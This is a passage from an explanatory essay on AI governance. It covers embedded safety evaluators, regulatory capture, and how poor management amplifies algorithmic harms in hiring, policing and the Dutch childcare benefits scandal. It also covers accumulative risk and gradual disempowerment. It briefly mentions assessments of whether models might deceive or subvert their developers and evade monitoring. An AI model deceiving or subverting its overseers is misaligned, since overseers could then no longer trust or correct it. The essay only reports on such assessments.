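Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is partly right, since bank examiners also sit among the staff and read internal papers, although they keep most of their findings confidential while METR publishes. But a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. In Pettit's terms, METR's presence makes Anthropic's power more visible without reducing it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic set a target of proposing by 15 December 2026 how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

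The OpenAI assessments are also narrow in subject, covering only whether models might deceive or subvert their developers and whether monitoring would catch it. Nobody is stationed at OpenAI to investigate how its contractors treat data workers or whether its models rank job applicants fairly.

### The leaked bill and the November statement

On 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill under discussion. It would not have required evaluators to have a licence. To block a model, the government would have had to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state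 laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

A month later, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and condemn "its reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the charges behind the statement: that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

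The signatories seem to agree about unchecked power, though they agree on little else about AI. Nate Soares, who warns that AI will probably kill everyone, signed alongside Émile P. Torres, a fierce critic of the movement that produced that warning, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Some signatories run companies and may enjoy seeing a competitor embarrassed, but that can't explain every signature. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, for example, signed a month after Anthropic had named his company as a possible evaluator.

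The charge about the pause is the best supported, since Anthropic did change its policy. The leaked bill gives some support to the charge about lobbying. The complaint about racing applies equally to OpenAI and Google, as the organisers accept when they describe "Anthropic and its rivals" as racing. They single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. Their criticism amounts to accusing a whole company of safetywashing, a term also used for benchmarks.

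Anthropic's long-standing defence, which predates the statement, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, people who take the dangers seriously should be among those building it. When it announced METR's access, it said that it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Amodei has also called for legal powers over companies like his own, including a government power to block risky training.

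The older argument, that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it, may be right as a forecast. Like a kindly master's defence of his power, though, it gives other people a reason to be glad about who holds power but no way to correct the company if it changes. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made nearly this point when he warned of a company that persuades itself that "its own dominance is the greater good". The call for legal limits is a much better answer, provided that the bills Anthropic circulates in private are as strict as the ones it describes in public.

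### Regulatory capture or self-regulation

Companies that ask for regulation attract suspicion of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules, or the regulator, to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally comes about this way. Amodei followed the September call for a slowdown with a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

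Regulation usually favours large companies through fixed costs. If obeying a law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion loses 0.01% of it, while one with revenue of $10 million loses half. The large company may willingly accept that cost if it drives the small one out of business. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting smaller developers from the main duties, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. For a company above that threshold, $5 million would be at most 1% of revenue.

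Under Amodei's plan, a company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would hurt the leading companies most, because those behind them could use the time to catch up, so it is an odd rule for a company to want if its aim is to stay ahead. The government also does not appear to be under Anthropic's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told investors its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". This is weak evidence, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings to avoid lawsuits.

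The better evidence for regulatory capture is the leniency of the leaked bill. It would override state laws and make it hard for a government to block a model, which would spare large developers trouble. People who suspect capture may therefore find stronger evidence in how the exceptions are drafted than in the demands for strict rules.

The opposite charge is that without such rules the companies regulate themselves. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why anyone gives private companies so much power over the future. Events in 2026 support this charge more strongly than the other. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause and OpenAI granted less access than its chief executive had promised, and neither needed anyone's permission. Even a captured regulator might face a hearing, a court case or a new government, whereas only concern for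 its reputation holds a company to a voluntary commitment.

The two charges are compatible, because in both cases the companies write the rules that apply to them. Both suggest much the same remedy, which is to give each company duties it cannot cancel and evaluators it can neither choose nor expel. A levy on developers could pay for the evaluators, so that they would not depend on a company for money or computers.

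A regulator with such powers needs checks as well. A president who could block any model by decree could use that power against a company that had annoyed him, or demand a favour in return for approval. The leaked bill was therefore right to involve a court. Its mistake was the word "imminent", because most of the evidence that a model is about to cause a catastrophe would be inside the company, and may not exist until it is too late for a court to act.

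## How poor management makes these harms larger

A small fault in an AI system does limited damage if somebody notices and corrects it. In a poorly managed organisation the fault can last for years. An organisation manages its AI poorly if any of these things is true:

- It has no record of which systems it uses.
- It doesn't test a system before relying on it.
- It doesn't monitor the results afterwards.
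- No particular person has to answer for the system.
- People affected by a decision can't appeal to anyone who could change it.

Suppose two benefits offices each receive 100,000 applications a year and use the same program, which wrongly rejects 1% of them. One office checks its results every month and finds the fault after rejecting about 83 people. The other never checks, and after five years it has wrongly rejected 5,000 people, sixty times as many.

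Poor management also leaves faults free to grow in five ways: through shared systems, feedback, deference to software, scattered responsibility and competitive haste.

### Shared systems

Suppose ten employers use independent hiring tests, and each test wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject a particular good applicant is one in ten billion (0.1^10). If all ten use the same test, and it always gives the same applicant the same result, the chance is 10%. Each employer still wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, so none of them would notice the difference from its own records.

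Real systems lie between these extremes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a program compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. On average, 41.8% of applications got a negative recommendation. If the recommendations for each position had been independent and negative at that rate, about one person in 6,000 would have got ten negative recommendations. That comparison is rough, because some positions were more selective than others.

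One reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. But some applicants were presumably weaker, and employers deciding independently would have rejected them repeatedly too. Bommasani and colleagues point to the American experiment with 83,000 invented applications, in which rejections looked independent. But its designers had made the applications equally attractive, so it included no weaker candidates for every employer to reject.

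Their simulation is more informative. They ran 939 real applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52. But applicants would have had to try 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) focuses on who ends up with a job rather than on rejections. Ten employers with ten vacancies will normally fill them whatever software they use, so a shared test need not increase unemployment. But it can keep the same people unemployed for a bad reason. The paper gives the example of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one company after another. He learned that they all used the same test, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

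Employers can also lose out by sharing a hiring algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled companies that take turns hiring their favourite remaining candidate. They showed that the companies can hire worse staff overall when they all use one accurate ranking than when each uses its own less accurate one, because separate rankings don't repeat each other's mistakes.

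### Feedback

Some systems affect the data they later learn from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. In the model, one police officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B.

1. Each day the software draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area.
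2. The officer finds a crime there with probability λ_A in area A or λ_B in area B. These are the true crime rates.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds a ball of that area's colour.

The officer records nothing in the area that he doesn't visit. If x is the share of red balls in the urn, the expected share of red among new balls is:

xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

Let the crime rate be 10% in A and 11% in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match crime, so A should get 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. The formula gives:

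| Red balls in the urn | Red balls among new ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 47.6% | 45.2% |
| 30% | 28.0% |

The red share of the urn falls to the correct level and then keeps falling, because the share of red among new balls is always lower than the share already in the urn. Ensign and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, B eventually gets practically all the patrols. If the two crime rates are equal, the final split depends on luck. With ten balls of each colour at the start, there is about a one in three chance that A ends up with less than 39% of patrols or more than 61%.

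But the proof concerns the very long run. When A's records grow by 1%, B's grow by about 1.1%, so A's must grow about a thousandfold before B has twice as many. Starting from ten crimes in each area, that would typically take one officer about 800 years. The process is faster when crime rates differ more and the software discards old records, as many systems do. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and giving each record a 1% chance of being discarded each day. The area with more drug use should have had 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

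Crime reports from residents help, because people can call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports count as much as officers' own discoveries, the paper's formula gives A a share of 46.4%, close to the correct 47.6%. But this assumes that residents report crime equally reliably everywhere.

A department can also correct the data. If it sends 90% of patrols to one area, it should discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and only 10% of those in the other area. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right level. The department needs a record of where the patrols went to do this. Employers have a similar problem, since they never see how well a rejected applicant would have worked. They could find out by hiring a few of these applicants at random.

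### Deference

Organisations often rely on a human reviewer to catch a program's mistakes, but the reviewer may learn to make the same mistakes. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this in several experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

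Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The answers were inconsistent, so the program's best guess was often the more common answer. In an extreme version, they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time.

Next, 50 new people did the task and saw the program's answer after giving their own. They changed their minds in about a third of the cases where its answer differed from theirs. More importantly, their first answers also shifted towards "more sad", from 49.9% before using the program to 56.3% on average while they worked with it and 61.4% in the final block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. An accurate program improved people's judgement, so the danger comes from faulty advice.

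People choosing staff have more time and more to lose than people judging faces in half a second. A hiring experiment comes closer to that situation. In it, 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst (University of Washington, 2025). The candidates were equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers controlled how biased the AI's recommendations were. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, people chose each group at about the same rate. With biased advice, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*).

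When the bias was severe, people's choices were only slightly less biased than the program's recommendations, according to HR Dive. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes for the job. That effect is useful but far too small to undo a severely biased program. The participants had no stake in the company, though, and a manager who will have to work with the new employee may check the recommendations more carefully.

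These findings are a problem for laws that treat a human reviewer as a safeguard. New York City's rules on hiring software have exemptions where people remain involved. According to GeekWire, Kyra Wilson warned that this could make selection more biased, because people sometimes trust technology more than each other.

### Scattered responsibility and haste

A fault can also last because nobody sees enough cases to notice it. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000, and 200 employers each use it on 1,000 applicants a year. Each employer unfairly rejects one person a year and gets at most one complaint, which is easy to mistake for ordinary disappointment. The software company could see all 200 cases, but it gets no complaints because applicants don't know its name. If the program gives no reasons, even the rejected applicants can't tell that anything went wrong.

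Competition gives companies a reason not to test their programs for harms. Imagine that two companies want the same €10 million contract, and testing would delay either one by three months. If both test or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, worth €5 million on average. If only one tests, the other wins. Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever its competitor does. When both skip them, neither gains an advantage and applicants face an untested program. A law requiring both companies to test would keep their chances even.

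There is little direct evidence of this from AI, because companies seldom disclose which tests they skipped. Aviation offers a better-documented case. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had contributed to Boeing's failures with the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing let software push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor, and kept the software out of pilots' manuals.

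### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest families. The tax authority pays in advance and settles the account later, so parents may have to return money. From 2011 the government made enforcement much harsher because it feared fraud.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a "risk classification model". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored new applications on a few dozen indicators. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People without it got higher risk scores. So did people on a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.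 The blacklist held about 250,000 people, and NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on it.

When the model selected a family, the authority suspended its payments and assigned an official to investigate, who could not see why the model had given the family a high score. Officials could label parents as fraudsters however small the error, and they reclaimed the entire benefit over a missing signature or a late contribution. A poor family with childcare costs of €15,000 would receive €14,400 and pay the other €600 itself. If it paid that €600 late, it could owe all €14,400, while a high earner who made the same mistake would owe €5,000.

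When parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically gave them a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which stopped them from repaying in instalments. It had adopted this rule to get through thousands of requests faster. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its own costs, so it had a reason to keep reclaiming money from innocent families.

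By the end of 2025, the Dutch government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house. Amnesty International describes debt, unemployment, evictions and divorces. Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 2,000 children from affected families, though that figure doesn't show how many they would have removed anyway. An independent investigation into one family linked the parents' and children's psychological problems to the scandal. The family's lawyer called this a first in a civil case, according to Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026).

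The algorithm caused only part of this.

| | What it contributed | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Higher risk scores for people without Dutch nationality | Officials would have investigated different families |
| Managers and officials | Nationality as an input, suspended payments, fraud labels, no explanations | Many parents could have corrected their mistakes |
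| The law, as courts applied it | Repayment of the full benefit for a small error | A small error would have cost a small sum |

The model's bias therefore helps to explain who suffered, but not why the penalty for a missing signature was ruinous. The model played no part in some families' cases. In 2014, officials who suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud stopped the benefits of parents who used it. The National Ombudsman's 2017 report on 232 of these families called their treatment disproportionately harsh. Amnesty International itself does not attribute all the harm to discrimination by the model.

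The courts should have stopped the all-or-nothing repayments, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld them until 2019. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the Dutch data protection authority, said the court's rulings against victims were "of an unprecedented seriousness" (Dutch News, *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021). The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

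In July 2020 the data protection authority found three unlawful uses of nationality: in the risk model, in searches for organised fraud, and in records of dual nationality. The tax authority should have deleted the dual nationality records in 2014. It still had them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021, about €2 for each of those people, and fined it again over the blacklist in April 2022. Such fines are a weak deterrent for a government body because they mostly move public money from one account to another.

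Redress has been slow. Judges ordered the redress agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed the date 14,083 times. People again waited years for a decision they could challenge, so the government repeated one of its original failings. The agency's quick first check also turned down 14,805 parents whom it later recognised as victims, about a third of all victims. Recognised victims get at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025.

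A July 2026 letter from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible, reported more than 20,000 claims for additional damage (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The foundation that most claimants choose was settling about 300 cases a month in September but needed to settle at least 675 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). Palmen aims to finish by the end of 2027, but Dagblad010 reports that the operation will probably miss that target (*Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). Each extra year costs about €200 million.

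The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the government had wrongly compensated at least 20,000 parents and that senior officials had ignored internal warnings (summarised in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the old mailing records show only that the authority sent a letter, not how parents responded, so nobody can settle the number without reassessing every case, which she refuses to do. If NRC is right, poor records first hurt innocent parents and later delayed their compensation.

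The legal consequences are still growing. In a set of parliamentary questions titled *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite a ruling published on 25 November that makes the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

It is less clear that the Dutch government has changed its use of algorithms. In 2024 the data protection authority said "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In May 2026 a state commission recommended that the government stop large-scale profiling for fraud (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026).

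### What audits and standards achieve

The best evidence that AI audits help comes from face analysis. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies from the *Gender Shades* audit in 2019, error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group. Being named in public seems to have prompted the improvement, although two companies are a small comparison group.

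An audit can also miss the harm by averaging results across positions. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 90%, which is above the regulators' 80% threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, they found that 10.6% of the positions with enough data fell clearly below the threshold for Black applicants. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. New York's official guidance lets a software company pool data from several employers for its audit, which could hide this pattern.

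Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in New York City and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the city's audit law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

In other fields, audit results have depended heavily on who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had some auditors assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and occasionally rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. This result supports independent funding for the evaluators who now work inside AI companies.

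Random inspections can work too. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with similar workplaces they had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. The inspectors had legal powers, which most AI auditors lack.

Publicity also seems important for incident reporting. Johnson found in 2020 that when the US workplace safety agency issued a press release about one company's violations, nearby companies in the same industry improved as much as they would have after 210 inspections. A confidential report to a regulator might not have this effect, but it could still help the regulator spot a fault that 200 employers have each seen once.

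Management standards have a mixed record. In a 2009 study, eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist for surgical teams, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists under government pressure, the rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. A checklist may save few lives if staff just tick the boxes instead of using it properly. The international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires organisations to assign responsibilities and assess risks. No study seems to have compared the harm done by certified and uncertified companies.

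There is even less evidence on impact assessments, in which an organisation examines possible harms before using a system. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, recommend more of them. The Dutch tax authority did not assess the effects on human rights before it used its model. An assessor would almost certainly have noticed an input labelled "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", but an assessment limited to the software would not have covered the €3,000 rule and the all-or-nothing repayments, which caused much of the harm.

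### When the system works as its owner intends

Better management helps an organisation achieve its aims, so it may not reduce harms that serve those aims. The Dutch authority wanted its fraud detection to pay for itself, and running it more efficiently might have meant reclaiming money from even more families. The outsourcing company Sama could have kept perfect records, tested every label and appointed a capable manager without raising its Kenyan workers' pay. Better monitoring could even have made it easier to raise their targets.

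An insurer has little reason to offer appeals if its mistakes are profitable. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year worth €2,000 each, and so keeps €2 million that it owes. An appeals office that cost €200,000 a year and returned €1.5 million to customers would leave the insurer €1.7 million a year worse off. A manager who cares only about profit won't open one, however well run the company is. The insurer might still keep records, test its software and monitor the results, because these also protect its own money.

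This objection is strongest for exploitation and corporate power, where the owner often gains from the harm, and weaker for leaks of personal data and many cases of bias. The hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied sent extra care to the wrong patients, which helped nobody, and its manufacturer worked with them on a version that reduced the measured bias by 84%. An employer that overlooks strong female candidates also loses good workers. In such cases, better management can remove much of the harm without changing who holds power.

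When the owner gains from a harm, someone else has to make preventing it more profitable. If a court made the insurer pay three times the value of every claim it wrongly refused, and enough customers sued, a €1.7 million appeals office would save the insurer more than it cost. Minimum wages and unions can do something similar for data workers. These remedies depend on good records, because a customer or worker can't prove a pattern that nobody wrote down. A company that profits from the pattern has a reason not to keep records, so the law has to require them.

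## How present harms relate to catastrophic risk

A company that skips tests to beat a competitor may release a biased hiring program or a model that helps someone make a weapon. Some researchers conclude that people should tackle present harms and catastrophes together, while others think the two compete for attention. The argument often conflates three claims, any of which could be true while the other two are false: that present and catastrophic harms share causes, that present harms can build up into a catastrophe, and that attention to one kind of harm takes attention from the other.

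### Shared causes

Besides haste, present harms and catastrophic risks share technical causes. For example, a model may learn a private phone number, a stereotype about nurses and a recipe for a nerve agent from the same training text, without the developer knowing about any of them.

A method that finds or removes one of these problems may therefore work on the others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety and ethics researchers both study machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Both groups also study how models represent ideas internally, ethics researchers to find bias and safety researchers to understand what a model is doing. But some measures help with only one kind of harm, and some reduce one kind while increasing the other.

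| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge from a model | Can protect private phone numbers | Can withhold weapons instructions |
| Letting outsiders test unreleased models | Can reveal bias, if they look for it | Can reveal deception or dangerous abilities |
| Paying data workers fairly | Reduces exploitation | Little or none |
| Scanning users' chats for attack plans | Reduces privacy | Could stop an attack |
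| Keeping a model's weights secret | Makes customers more dependent on the developer | Makes misuse harder |

Safety is a weak argument for data workers' labour rights. Higher pay may improve safety, since rushed and unhappy workers make more labelling errors, but if a developer found a cheaper way to catch the errors, the argument would no longer apply and the workers would still be underpaid. In the Kenyan case, the safety measure caused the harm, because OpenAI's filter depended on people reading descriptions of child abuse.

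The claim that present harms and catastrophic risks share causes holds best for harms that come from what a model has learned or from careless testing. It fails for harms that come from one party's weak bargaining position, such as unemployment in Nairobi, which better model testing would not reduce.

### From small harms to collapse

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden event. In the standard example, a superhuman system with the goal of making paperclips takes control of the world's resources and kills everyone in the process. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this a "decisive" risk and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The process has four stages:

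1. Different AI systems cause local damage, such as disinformation in one country and job losses in another.
2. The damage spreads through the links between economies, governments and armed forces.
3. The effects reinforce one another. For example, a government that fears unrest watches its citizens more closely, and they trust it less.
4. Society becomes worse at correcting its mistakes, and a shock that it would once have survived brings it down.

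Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, a few technology companies hold most AI capabilities, and people can no longer tell real recordings from fake ones. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

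Present harms could raise existential risk without killing anyone themselves, by making the world less able to recover from a global shock. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of such a shock this century, and a healthy world would fail to recover from one in 1,000 of them. The existential risk is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. If years of surveillance and disinformation raise the failure rate to one in 100, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000, although the shock is no more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that present AI could increase other existential risks in this way.

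The 2040 story supports this modest version better than the idea that small harms can add up to a collapse by themselves, because most of the destruction follows from a blackout across three continents, which is already a catastrophe. The four disputed harms also contribute unequally: loss of privacy and corporate power are prominent, discriminatory profiling appears among the rights violations, and exploited data workers do not appear.

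One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its prospects for good. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

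Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to monitor the effects and look for signs that society is close to a critical threshold. But Kasirzadeh doesn't specify where any threshold lies, so a regulator can't yet tell whether a particular leak of personal data brings society measurably closer to collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas real people notice what is happening and resist. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits both views. Courts and officials reinforced each other's mistakes for years, but parents, journalists and members of parliament eventually forced a correction. Present harms accumulate if new damage comes faster than such corrections.

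### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another slow route to existential catastrophe. It requires no triggering disaster and no AI system that plots against people. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures now broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
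2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for instance, and then use that influence to get richer.
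6. If people lose influence in all of them, they may end up unable to command resources or affect their own future, and perhaps unable to secure food and shelter. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The second premise is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and can be less attentive to their citizens. Suppose a government gets €80 of every €100 in tax from workers. If a tenth of them go on strike, it loses €8. If AI companies later pay €90 of every €100 and workers only €10, the same strike costs it €1. Soldiers and police officers can also check a government by refusing orders, as long as it needs them. People planning an AI-enabled coup would remove that check on purpose.

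Oil has not always had this effect. Norway has earned a great deal from it for decades and is still a democracy, though its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry and its citizens still pay high taxes. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens' work, at least if it still depends on that work to some extent.

An exploiter needs the victim's work, which gives workers some leverage if they can organise, whereas gradual disempowerment begins when nobody needs their work any more. Underpaying data workers is therefore not an early stage of gradual disempowerment, and if automation ended their exploitation, that could be a bad sign.

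Kulveit and colleagues expect readers to object that states, markets and culture keep each other in check. They reply that the influence these systems have on each other can also do damage, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway governments and public attitudes. A remedy can also shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a job, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. These examples show that checks can fail, but are not evidence that they usually will.

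*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about the legal status of AI agents, makes the simplest counterargument, which is that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised ministers and carried out decisions, leaving voters with less and less to decide. A parliament would still have real influence if it had kept the power to switch these systems off and could manage without them.

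*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions is bad. An AI system that reliably pursued people's interests might make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans, and society could deal with problems as they appeared. The post's guess is that catastrophe by this route is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a member of Kulveit's team replies that people might fail to cooperate even if each had a perfectly loyal AI representative. For example, rival states with brilliant AI diplomats might still fail to stop an arms race. The reply leaves open whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

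The argument is weakest on permanence. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires people to lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The first five premises make the loss plausible, but they give less reason to think it would be irreversible. People who are still rich, educated and able to organise might reverse it, so the case for permanence depends on AI being strong enough to stop them.

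### Whether extinction warnings reduce concern

The complaint that extinction gets too much attention became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint is partly a claim about psychology, which researchers have tested.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

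Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how people who had read about existential risks differed from the control group in their views on immediate harms. A minus sign means less concern.

| Judgement about immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
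| They are likely (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| They would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the +0.18 was statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from a distraction effect. The −0.42 narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. Averaging those two results, weighted by sample size, gives about −0.09 on a ten-point scale, which is tiny. Every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

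These results are strong evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias. But participants answered soon after reading five short items, which is different from years of news coverage. They could also rate every danger highly because they didn't have to choose between them. Hoes's summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more careful than the paper's title. She says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

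### How rarely the two fields meet

Researchers could be dividing their attention between present harms and catastrophic risk even if the public isn't. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had written papers together. Most collaborations stayed within one field. They also counted the steps between researchers, where two people who have written a paper together are one step apart. Of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random.

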